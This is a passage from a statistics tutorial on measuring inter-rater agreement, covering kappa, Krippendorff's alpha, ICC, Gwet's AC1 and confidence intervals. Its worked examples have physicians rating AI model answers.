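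The name "Fleiss' kappa" is confusing because the statistic extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. An extension of Cohen's kappa to several raters also exists, but researchers use it less often. When a paper reports "kappa" for three or more raters without specifying which, it usually means Fleiss' kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item. Klaus Krippendorff developed a coefficient without this restriction for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. It is based on disagreement:

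alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, starts by counting every pair of ratings in both orders, so that it doesn't matter who gave which. An answer that one physician accepted and another rejected counts once as accept–reject and once as reject–accept. For two categories, two raters and no missing ratings, the formula then becomes

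alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (a × r),

where n is the total number of ratings, d the number of disputed items, a the number of acceptances and r the number of rejections. In the running example this gives 1 − (239 × 18) / (198 × 42) = 1 − 4,302 / 8,316 = 0.48.

The table compares the results. It adds a fourth coefficient, S, in which every category is equally likely by chance.

| Coefficient | Source of expected agreement | Expected agreement | Value |
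|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each column's own acceptance rate | 0.711 | 0.481 |
| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | All ratings pooled | 0.711 | 0.481 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All ratings pooled, with a correction for small samples | 0.710 | 0.483 |
| S | Equal chances for every category | 0.500 | 0.700 |

Kappa and pi are nearly equal because the first and second raters accepted almost the same number of answers, 100 and 98. This was likely because every physician was assigned to both roles equally often. Alpha differs from pi only in the small-sample correction, which multiplies the ratio of observed to expected disagreement by 239/240. The correction matters more when there are few ratings. In an example by Krippendorff with two observers and ten items, alpha is 0.10, while pi would be 0.05.

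S is far higher than the other three statistics for the same ratings because it defines chance differently. Artstein and Poesio object that researchers can raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the developer's form had also offered "cannot judge" and no physician had ticked it, S would be 0.775. Gwet's AC1 also gives higher values than kappa when nearly all items get the same rating.

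### Missing and unequal numbers of ratings

Alpha can be calculated directly from a table with missing ratings. The calculation uses all ratings on items rated at least twice and ignores items with only one rating. In the running example, it excludes the 480 answers with a single rating, so alpha measures agreement only on the overlap sample.

Alpha weights each item by its number of ratings, so an item with ten ratings counts five times as much as an item with two. In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians rated each answer in the core set and two rated each of the others, not counting tie-breaks. The core set makes up about 5% of the answers but would supply about 22% of the ratings in a single alpha for the whole study. If the core questions were easier than the rest, this would make the physicians look more consistent than they were. Calculating alpha separately for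 each set would avoid the problem.

The calculation should exclude ratings collected only to settle disagreements. Suppose a third physician judged the 18 disputed answers in the running example, accepting nine and rejecting nine. Adding these ratings would raise alpha from 0.48 to 0.56, even though the first two physicians would still disagree as often, because each new rating would match one of the two existing ones.

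### When some disagreements are worse than others

The calculations so far count every disagreement the same, which can be misleading on a scale with more than two levels. Suppose the developer runs a pilot in which the same two physicians rate 100 answers as poor, adequate or good.

| | Second: poor | Second: adequate | Second: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: poor | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
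| First: adequate | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| First: good | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 15 | 34 | 51 | 100 |

The physicians agree on 70 answers. Expected agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.34 + 0.50 × 0.51 = 0.397, so ordinary kappa is (0.70 − 0.397) / (1 − 0.397) = 0.50. But 29 of the 30 disagreements are only one level apart, and the other is between poor and good.

Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 for such cases. The researcher gives each kind of disagreement a penalty, and then

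weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance).

The most common choice is quadratic weights, where the penalty grows with the square of the distance between levels. If a two-level disagreement has a penalty of 1, a one-level disagreement has a penalty of ¼. The observed average penalty is (29 × ¼ + 1 × 1) / 100 = 0.0825. By chance, we would expect about 45.2 one-level disagreements and 15.15 two-level disagreements, for an average penalty of (45.2 × ¼ + 15.15) / 100 = 0.2645. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.0825 / 0.2645 = 0.69.

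The increase from 0.50 to 0.69 comes mainly from how rare the worst disagreements were. By chance alone, the physicians would have given opposite ends of the scale to about 15 of the answers, but they did so for only one. Different penalties would give different results for the same 100 answers.

| Choice of penalties | Poor or adequate | Adequate or good | Poor or good | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
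| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic | ¼ | ¼ | 1 | 0.69 |
| Strict about "poor" | 1 | ¼ | 1 | 0.56 |
| "Adequate" and "good" merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |

Choosing weights means deciding how serious a near miss is, which depends on what the levels mean. If "poor" means the answer could harm a patient, calling a poor answer adequate is a serious error. Quadratic weights would treat it as no worse than calling an adequate answer good, so the fourth row would suit that scale better. Weights can also be used for categories with no natural order. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of psychiatric diagnosis, where a clinician would probably find it worse to confuse neurosis with psychosis than with a personality disorder.

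Merging two levels of a rating scale is also a choice of weights, because it sets the penalty for confusing them to zero. Bologna and colleagues did this when they reduced their five-point scale to three.

Researchers should choose the weights before they collect the ratings, since otherwise they could try several sets and report the one that gives the highest kappa. They should also name the weights when they report a weighted kappa. In the pilot, a reader who saw only "weighted kappa = 0.69" could not tell whether the physicians agreed well on which answers were poor.

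Weighted kappa, like ordinary kappa, is for two fixed raters. If the pairs change between items, Krippendorff's alpha can also weight disagreements by their size, with a choice of distances between the levels. For the pilot, alpha is 0.51 if every disagreement counts equally. It is 0.67 with ordinal distances, which use only the order of the levels and the number of ratings at each, and 0.69 with interval distances, which treat the levels as evenly spaced numbers and square the differences. In an example by Krippendorff with four observers and 12 items, the same three choices give 0.74, 0.82 and 0.85.

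### The intraclass correlation

On a longer numerical scale, such as 0 to 100, exact matches are rare, so percent agreement is not very informative. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is a ratio of variances. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average.

The starting point is to split each score into parts:

score = overall average + effect of the item + effect of the rater + remainder

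The item effect is how much better or worse the item is than average, as an unlimited number of raters would see it. The rater effect is severity. The remainder covers everything else, such as a physician's particular dislike of one answer, or a lapse of attention. The ICC is then the share of the variance that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

An ICC near 1 means that scores differ almost entirely because the items differ, while one near 0 means that they differ mostly because of who rated the item and other noise. A low ICC can also mean that the items barely differ in quality, which leaves little variance in the numerator.

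The ICC is closely related to the earlier coefficients. If the levels in the pilot are scored 1, 2 and 3, the item variance is 0.368 and the remainder is 0.167. The severity variance is practically zero because the two physicians' averages are 2.35 and 2.36. The ICC is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.167) = 0.69, the same as kappa with quadratic weights. Banerjee and colleagues note that statisticians proved this link in 1973. For yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, a simple ICC is nearly the same as Scott's pi, and it is again 0.48 in the running example.

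The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several forms, which differ in what counts as error. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark say the choice depends on how the raters were assigned and how researchers will use the scores (*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*).

**Agreement or consistency.** Suppose one physician scores three answers 8, 6 and 3, and another, who is always two points stricter, scores them 6, 4 and 1. The ICC for consistency is 1 because it ignores differences in severity, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.76 because it counts them as error. Absolute agreement is the right form if a fixed score matters, such as when a developer will release a model only if its answers average at least 7. Consistency is enough for ranking answers if the same people rated all of them.

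Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their errors, so an average is more reliable than any single rating. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can be calculated for both from the same data. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers assessed guidelines for treating a disease of the blood vessels. The ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer, which the paper calls "substantial", and 0.91 for the average of all four, which it calls "almost perfect".

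Whether to report the ICC for a single rating or for an average depends on how researchers use the scores afterwards, not on how many raters took part in the agreement check. In the running example, the 480 unchecked ratings each come from one rater, so the single-rating ICC applies to them. The ICC for an average of two would make them look more reliable than they are.

Software and papers use different names for these forms. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten of them. In the older notation, ICC(1,1) is for items with separate sets of raters, ICC(2,1) is absolute agreement for a single rating, and ICC(3,1) is consistency for a single rating. Replacing the final 1 with "k" means the average of k ratings. A paper that reports only "the ICC" omits the form, which readers need to interpret the value.

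### An ICC for a split workload

The standard formulas apply when every rater scores every item, or when each item has its own raters who score nothing else. In the second case, nobody can separate rater severity from the remaining variation, because no rater scores more than one item. Agreement and consistency then become the same thing, and only the "one-way" ICC is available.

Most split workloads fall between the two, because raters see different but overlapping sets of items. Researchers often use a one-way ICC anyway. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on a collection of acted emotional speech, not every listener judged every recording. The paper reports only one-way ICCs, which were 0.75 for one listener and 0.99 for the average of several.

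The general tool for such designs is a mixed model, also called a random-effects model. It uses the same equation as above but treats the item and rater effects as random draws from larger groups. The software finds the variances that make the available scores most likely, so missing combinations of rater and item need no special treatment. This works if the researchers planned the gaps or left them to chance, but the estimates can be wrong if, for example, they requested second ratings only for answers that looked doubtful.

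Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, tested the approach on 48,000 simulated datasets, with pools of three to ten raters and two or three ratings per item. Mixed models fitted by maximum likelihood gave estimates of both agreement and consistency that were accurate on average in every condition. The one-way formula also estimated agreement accurately but systematically underestimated consistency. A one-way ICC is therefore a reasonable shortcut if the researcher needs only absolute agreement, though it does not separate differences in rater severity from other error.

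Their simulations used continuous scores. Yes-or-no verdicts are harder to model. *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, an earlier version of the work by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, found that a Bayesian method was the most accurate for such verdicts, though slow. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior assumption about which values are plausible.

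Consistency also needs a different definition when raters split the workload. If different people rated two answers, a difference in their severity can change which answer scores higher, so part of the severity variance has to count as error. How much depends on how often two answers have different raters. If six physicians each rate a sixth of the answers, two answers picked at random have different raters about five times in six, so about five sixths of the severity variance counts as error when each answer has one rating.

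The table gives an invented example in which the item variance is 4, the severity variance is 1 and the remainder is 3.

| Form of the ICC | One rating per answer | Average of two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50 | 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.67 |
| Consistency, all physicians rate all answers | 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57 | 4 / (4 + 1.5) = 0.73 |
| Consistency, six physicians with equal shares | 4 / (4 + 0.83 + 3) = 0.51 | 4 / (4 + 0.33 + 1.5) = 0.69 |

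When physicians split the workload, consistency is hardly better than absolute agreement for a single rating. The exception is a comparison between two answers that the same physician rated, such as model A's and model B's answers to the same question, because that physician's severity affects both ratings.

Researchers can estimate the three variances from a small sample and use them to plan the rest of the study. In an example by ten Hove and colleagues, a project has 600 videos of children playing. Six assistants each rate 20 videos from a pilot set of 60, so that every video in the set gets two ratings. The researchers can then calculate how reliable one, two or three ratings per video would be, and decide how many to collect.

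Older guides also have researchers decide whether the raters are "fixed", meaning that the study includes everyone whose ratings could matter. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that this is almost never true. In the running example, the developer wants to know how physicians in general would rate the models' answers, and the six on the panel are only a sample.

### Which statistic suits which study?

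Ten Hove and colleagues point out that agreement in the same dataset can be rated anywhere from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient, and that this tempts researchers to look for the one that gives the best result. Choosing the coefficient based on the study design, before collecting any ratings, removes that temptation.

For the running example, a suitable report would give the four counts, the percent agreement of 85% and an alpha of 0.48. Readers who prefer another two-category coefficient could calculate it from the counts.

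| Type of rating | Who rates the items | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | The same two people rate every item | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Raters change, with two ratings per item | Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Three or more ratings per item, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
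| Yes or no, or unordered categories | The number of ratings per item varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered levels | The same two people rate every item | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Ordered levels | Any other design | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal or interval distances |
| Numerical scores | Everyone rates every item | ICC for agreement or consistency |
| Numerical scores | Raters share some items | ICC from a mixed model |
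| Numerical scores | Every item has its own raters | One-way ICC |

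## When does an agreement statistic mislead?

In the running example, the same 120 pairs of verdicts give a percent agreement of 85%, which looks reassuring, and a kappa of 0.48, which looks mediocre. The two figures differ so much because the physicians found most of the answers acceptable. Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common a category is among the items, and it also depends on whether one rater is stricter than the other.

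### Three tables of 120 answers

The table compares the running example with two invented studies of the same size.

| | Running example | Balanced study | Lopsided study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 51 | 114 |
| Both reject | 12 | 51 | 0 |
| Only the first rater accepts | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Only the second rater accepts | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Expected agreement | 0.711 | 0.500 | 0.951 |
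| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

In the balanced study, each physician accepts half the answers, so unrelated verdicts would match half the time. The physicians' agreement is 35 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, which gives 0.70. In the running example, chance alone would produce 71% agreement, and the physicians' agreement is 14 points above that, out of a possible 29.

In the lopsided study, each physician accepts 117 of the 120 answers. The physicians' verdicts match on 95.0% of the answers, but unrelated verdicts would match on 95.1%, so kappa falls just below zero. *High agreement but low kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) calls it a paradox that very high agreement can go with a very low kappa when nearly all the ratings fall into one category.

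The low kappa in the lopsided study does reflect a real lack of agreement about which answers to reject. Each physician rejected three answers, and they had none in common, so a rejection by one gives no reason to expect a rejection from the other. This holds whether all 120 answers were fine and the six rejections were slips, or six answers were bad and each physician missed three of them.

### Equally good raters can get very different kappas

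Suppose again that two physicians each judge 92% of good answers and 92% of bad answers correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on about 85% of the answers whatever the share of good ones, but their kappa changes a great deal with that share.

| Share of answers that are truly acceptable | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of a physician's rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
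| 50% | 85% | 0.71 | 92% |
| 89% | 85% | 0.48 | 59% |
| 95% | 85% | 0.31 | 38% |
| 99% | 85% | 0.09 | 10% |

If a developer improves a model from 89% to 95% acceptable answers, kappa could therefore fall from 0.48 to 0.31 even if the same physicians rate just as carefully. The drop would not mean that they had become worse raters.

But the fall matters because, as the last column shows, nine in ten rejections are false alarms when only one answer in a hundred is bad. The physicians only occasionally reject a good answer, but good answers are so common that these mistakes far outnumber the bad answers they catch. Kappa describes how well these physicians sort this particular set of answers, not how skilled they are.

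### When one rater is stricter

Kappa also depends on whether the disagreements run in one direction. Suppose two physicians read 120 answers. Both accept 66, both reject 18, and they disagree on 36. If each physician accepts 18 of the disputed answers, kappa is 0.29. If the first physician accepts all 36, kappa rises to 0.35, although the two now clearly apply different standards. Their acceptance rates are 85% and 55% instead of 70% each, which lowers expected agreement from 0.58 to 0.535. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a second paradox.

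The higher value is defensible for some purposes. Two physicians whose disagreements all go in the same direction may rank the answers identically but use different thresholds for acceptability, which a clearer rubric could correct. But a developer who wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable would get 85% from one physician and 55% from the other. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha pool all the ratings, so they are 0.29 in both cases.

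It therefore helps to report each rater's acceptance rate alongside the coefficient. In the running example, the column totals of 100 and 98 combine ratings from all six physicians, so the developer has to compare each physician with the colleagues who read the same answers.

### AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in the early 2000s as a coefficient that would not collapse when agreement is high and one category dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance:

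AC1 = (Po − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. In the running example p is 0.825, so E is 2 × 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.289, and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.79.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain the reasoning behind E, the chance agreement in AC1. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess on the others by tossing a fair coin. E is the probability that at least one rater guesses and the two verdicts match. A guess produces a match half the time, so E is half the share of items on which at least one rater guesses.

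Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts split, treating an even split as a hint of guessing. The estimate, 4p(1 − p), is 58% of the answers in the running example, 10% in the lopsided study and 100% in the balanced one. The 100% estimate is odd for physicians, who might accept exactly half the answers because exactly half are good.

For two categories, prevalence-adjusted kappa is identical to the coefficient S, which is twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement.

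| | Running example | Balanced study | Lopsided study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

AC2 is the weighted form of AC1, for ordered scales on which ratings that are close but not identical count as partial agreement. In the earlier pilot with the levels poor, adequate and good, AC2 with linear weights is 0.69, while kappa with the same weights is 0.59.

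### The dispute over AC1

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, makes the case for AC1 with clinical data. Pairs of interviewers, most of them psychiatrists, assessed patients in Thailand for personality disorders. In the four pairs the researchers analysed, kappa ranged from 0 to 1 across the disorders, while AC1 stayed between 0.75 and 1. In one pair, which saw ten patients, one interviewer diagnosed dependent personality disorder in a single patient and the other in none. They agreed on 90% of the patients, but kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.89.

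Wongpakaran and colleagues argue that clinicians who agree this often would reasonably expect a high reliability coefficient, and they recommend AC1 in place of kappa or alongside it. It is hard to draw any conclusion from a coefficient that depends so much on one patient. Still, AC1's closeness to percent agreement is only weak evidence in its favour, because a chance correction is supposed to correct percent agreement.

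Vach and Gerke object that E is also the *disagreement* expected between two independent raters with the same acceptance rate. On their reading, AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which is why it rises as the verdicts become more lopsided. In their example, two raters each accept 90% of the items and never reject the same one. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible with those acceptance rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

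The lopsided study has the same problem. Two physicians who accepted 97.5% of the answers at random, without reading any, would on average get an AC1 of 0.95, the same as the physicians in the table. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's argument that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured the bias against a true value defined with the same coin-toss assumptions. They leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use.

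In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested software in which a language model answers questions from retrieved passages, then checks whether the passages support each statement in its answers. Two people independently checked the same statements. The table gives the results for 175 statements about a policy document.

| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
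| The model and a person (average) | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

AC1 is nearly the same in both rows, but kappa differs. The published figures imply that one person marked 15 statements as unsupported, the other marked seven of those 15, and the model marked only one, which neither person had marked. Rehman and colleagues describe the model's agreement with the people as very strong, though they note that the model and the people seldom marked the same statements as unsupported. The model's near-zero kappa is more useful than its AC1 for judging a tool meant to find unsupported statements.

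Percent agreement directly estimates how often a second rater would have given the same verdict, and AC1 adds little to that estimate. A high AC1 is also not evidence that raters can tell bad answers from good ones.

### Tests against known answers

Most arguments in this dispute rest on algebra and invented tables, but Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. From 9,950 pairs of judgements, they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how unevenly the items were spread over the categories.

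The researchers designed the bars so that people would guess only between the longest and the second longest. Two people who both guess are then as likely to match on the wrong bar as on the right one. They therefore took chance agreement to be twice the share of wrong matches, and subtracted it from percent agreement to get the true reliability.

| | True reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
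|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all sessions | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Items spread 50–50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Items spread 75–25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Items spread 99–1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Share of the variation in true reliability explained | – | 84% | 72% | 31% |

Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha did about as badly as kappa. The uneven spread hardly changed how much people guessed, but it lowered kappa to almost zero. People guessed more as items got harder, and true chance agreement rose from 2% on the easiest items to 38% on the hardest, but kappa's expected agreement fell from 63% to 51%. At least in this experiment, kappa's correction for chance did not track guessing.

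The result is evidence against reading kappa as agreement after guesses are removed. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the study's measure of true reliability favoured percent agreement from the start. That measure was percent agreement minus a correction, and it gave every item equal weight, so it would barely fall if raters failed on a rare category, which is the failure Vach and Gerke care about. The method also counts every shared error as luck. That is reasonable for bars on a screen, but physicians who learned the same outdated dose would agree on a wrong answer without guessing. Zhao and colleagues ask for more experiments to check their findings.

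### Reporting agreement for each category

The developer can avoid choosing between the coefficients by reporting agreement separately for acceptances and rejections. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends this as the most informative measure for clinicians. The formulas are

agreement on acceptable = 2 × both accept / all acceptances

agreement on unacceptable = 2 × both reject / all rejections

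In the running example, the physicians gave 198 acceptances and 42 rejections. Agreement is 180 / 198 = 0.91 on acceptable answers and 24 / 42 = 0.57 on unacceptable ones. The chance that the other physician gave the same rating is therefore 91% for an acceptance but only 57% for a rejection.

| | Running example | Balanced study | Lopsided study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on acceptable answers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
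| Agreement on unacceptable answers | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Neither figure corrects for chance, so each needs a baseline. If the physicians' verdicts in the running example were unrelated, the figures would be about 0.83 for acceptable answers and 0.17 for unacceptable ones. The physicians matched on little more than half of rejections, but that is far better than chance. Both figures are 0.48 of the way from their baselines to perfect agreement, and 0.48 is the value of Scott's pi. A single coefficient therefore can't show that the physicians agree well on one category and poorly on the other.

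The figure for the rarer category is also less certain because it is calculated from fewer answers: here, the 30 that at least one physician rejected. If no physician rejects any answer, the figure is undefined.

Some researchers report several agreement statistics instead of one. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* gives kappa, percent agreement and AC1 because some of the items its raters checked were rare. With two raters and two categories, readers can calculate all three from the four counts in the two-by-two table of ratings.

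### When the ratings barely vary

When very few items fall in one category, a single verdict can determine kappa. In another part of their study, Rehman and colleagues had the two people check whether retrieved passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported 30 statements in reference answers. One person found support for all 30 and the other for 29. They agreed on 97% of the statements and AC1 was 0.97, but kappa was 0. Kappa is always 0 when one rater uses a single category and the other uses both, because observed and expected agreement are equal. If the first person had rejected the same statement as the second, kappa would have been 1.

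Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, had two surgeons judge 120 answers about complications of wisdom tooth removal. Both found that all 120 answers recognised the complication, so agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because all the ratings fell into one category. Both also flagged the same single answer as potentially harmful, which gave a kappa of 1.000. If one surgeon had missed it, agreement would still have been 99%, but kappa would have been 0. Karaca and colleagues warn against reading much into a perfect kappa that rests on one case.

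Ordered scales have the same problem, which statisticians call restricted range. If the items hardly differ, tiny disagreements are large compared with the differences between items. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale, from naive engagement with the user's claims to a stable clinical view of them.

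Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for all the replies together, but ranged from below zero to 0.84 when calculated separately for each model. The negative values came from four models whose replies never rose above the lowest stage. The students agreed most about these four, but because almost every rating was the same, an occasional stray rating was enough to push alpha below chance level.

Pooling very different items can make kappa misleadingly high. Suppose two physicians recognise models A and B by their writing style, and each accepts a random 95% of A's answers and a random 35% of B's. Kappa would be about 0 for either model alone, but about 0.40 for a pool with equal numbers of answers from both, even though neither physician distinguished good answers from bad ones by the same model. A separate table for each model would reveal this.

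Pooling criteria can mislead in the same way. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) used a list of features to rate 89 models that analyse satellite images. Two raters both rated 20 of the models and divided the rest. The researchers reported AC1 because nearly all the models had the same rating on several features, which can make kappa low even when raters mostly agree. Yet when the yes-or-no features were pooled, kappa was 0.92 and AC1 was 0.95.

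Pooling the features probably explains why the expected paradox did not appear. Nearly every model came with what was needed to repeat its published tests, and none had a documented way of estimating uncertainty. Two raters who ticked "yes" for the first feature and "no" for the second without checking any model would agree perfectly, and kappa for the two features together would be 1. The pooled kappa therefore shows little about whether the raters could identify the exceptions on any one feature.

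### Can a threshold settle the matter?

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word. Wongpakaran and colleagues present three common scales for kappa, which can give different words for the same value.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.48 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good |
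| 0.78 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |

Landis and Koch's scale is the best-known scale for interpreting agreement statistics. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they recommended it as a guideline for practitioners despite its arbitrary divisions. They did not base those divisions on the consequences of disagreement in any particular field.

Many researchers also apply the scale to AC1. With the same verdicts, the running example would then go from "moderate" (a kappa of 0.48) to "substantial" (an AC1 of 0.79). Agreement between the two raters who accepted 90% of the items and agreed as little as possible would also count as "substantial". Vach and Gerke reject this use of the labels, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

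Krippendorff, writing about content analysis, advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are stricter than the labels, and they are meant for alpha, so they don't carry over to AC1 or AC2 either.

*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of coefficient can matter near a cut-off. Four oncologists used a four-point scale to rate how far four models' treatment plans for 151 patients agreed with the hospital's decisions. About 87% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale. AC2 was 0.70 and alpha was 0.63 for the same ratings. Babic and colleagues called the agreement high based on AC2 and described the alpha as acceptable, but the alpha is below Krippendorff's lower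 cut-off. The uneven ratings probably account for much of the gap between the coefficients. The two coefficients may also have penalised near misses differently, but the description of the statistics doesn't specify the penalties.

Whether raters meet a fixed cut-off also depends on the answers they rate. With a threshold of 0.667, the equally skilled physicians described earlier would pass on a set where half the answers were bad (kappa 0.71) but fail on a set where 11% were bad (kappa 0.48). A developer could exploit this. Adding 40 obviously dangerous answers that both physicians rejected to the overlap sample in the running example would raise kappa from 0.48 to 0.76, even though the physicians would still disagree on the same 18 answers.

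The acceptable level of disagreement depends on how the developer will use the ratings. A developer who uses them to identify dangerous answers before release should look first at the agreement of 0.57 on unacceptable answers, which means that a second physician would accept more than four in ten of the answers the first rejected. A developer who wants only a rough estimate of how many answers are acceptable may tolerate this if the physicians are about equally strict. The developer should set the required level of agreement before seeing the ratings, and state it for the category and coefficient that matter to the decision.

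## How many outputs need a second rating, and which ones?

A developer who has decided in advance how much agreement is enough still has to find out whether the physicians reach it. The kappa of 0.48 in the running example is an estimate from only 120 of the 600 answers, and a different random choice of 60 questions would have given a somewhat different kappa. The estimate therefore has a margin of error, like the result of an opinion poll.

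### The margin of error of kappa

The standard error measures how much kappa would typically vary from one random sample of items to another. For two raters it is approximately

SE = √( Po(1 − Po) / [n(1 − Pe)²] ),

where n is the number of double-rated items. In the running example:

1. Po(1 − Po) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.
2. n(1 − Pe)² is 120 × 0.289² = 10.0.
3. The standard error is the square root of 0.1275 / 10.0, or 0.113.
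4. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.48, from about 0.26 to 0.70.

On Landis and Koch's scale, that interval runs from "fair" to "substantial". Percent agreement is much more precise, with an interval of 79% to 91%. Kappa's interval is about three and a half times as wide because the formula divides by 1 − Pe, which is small when most answers are acceptable. The agreement of 0.57 on unacceptable answers is based on only 30 answers and has an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75.

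| Double-rated answers | Margin of error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.44 | 0.04 to 0.92 |
| 60 | ±0.31 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 120 | ±0.22 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| 300 | ±0.14 | 0.34 to 0.62 |
| 587 | ±0.10 | 0.38 to 0.58 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, so a margin of ±0.10 would require a second rating for nearly all 600.

The formula that gives 587 assumes that the overlap sample is a small part of a much larger collection, but 587 is nearly all of the 600 answers. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, point out that a sample's share of the whole hardly matters until that share becomes large. If the developer only wants to estimate kappa for these 600 answers, about 300 double-rated answers would be enough for ±0.10, and the existing 120 give about ±0.20. The figure of 587 applies if the developer wants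 to generalise to further answers of the same kind.

The formula also treats expected agreement as known, although the developer estimated it from the same 120 answers. A fuller formula that allows for this gives an interval of 0.28 to 0.69, which is hardly different. Software can introduce a worse error. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that common packages often calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow. In the running example, the interval would be 0.30 to 0.66.

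Vanbelle and colleagues also caution that even the better formula is unreliable for two raters with fewer than 30 items, or when agreement is above about 0.90. In one of their examples, two obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agreed on 85% of the recordings, the same as the physicians in the running example, and kappa was 0.69 with an interval of 0.38 to 1.00. The interval reaches the maximum possible value of kappa, which is a sign that the approximation is failing.

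### Two answers to the same question

All these intervals are calculated as if the 120 answers were independent. But the answers come from only 60 questions, and the same two physicians rated both answers to each. If a question is ambiguous, or concerns a treatment that the two physicians view differently, they may well disagree about both answers. In the extreme case, where they always agree on both or disagree on both, the 120 answers would provide only as much evidence as 60 independent ones, and the interval would be 0.17 to 0.79. The correct interval is probably narrower than that but wider than 0.26 to 0.70.

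The developer can estimate the interval by resampling whole questions, a version of a method called the bootstrap:

1. List the 60 questions, each with both of its answers and all four verdicts.
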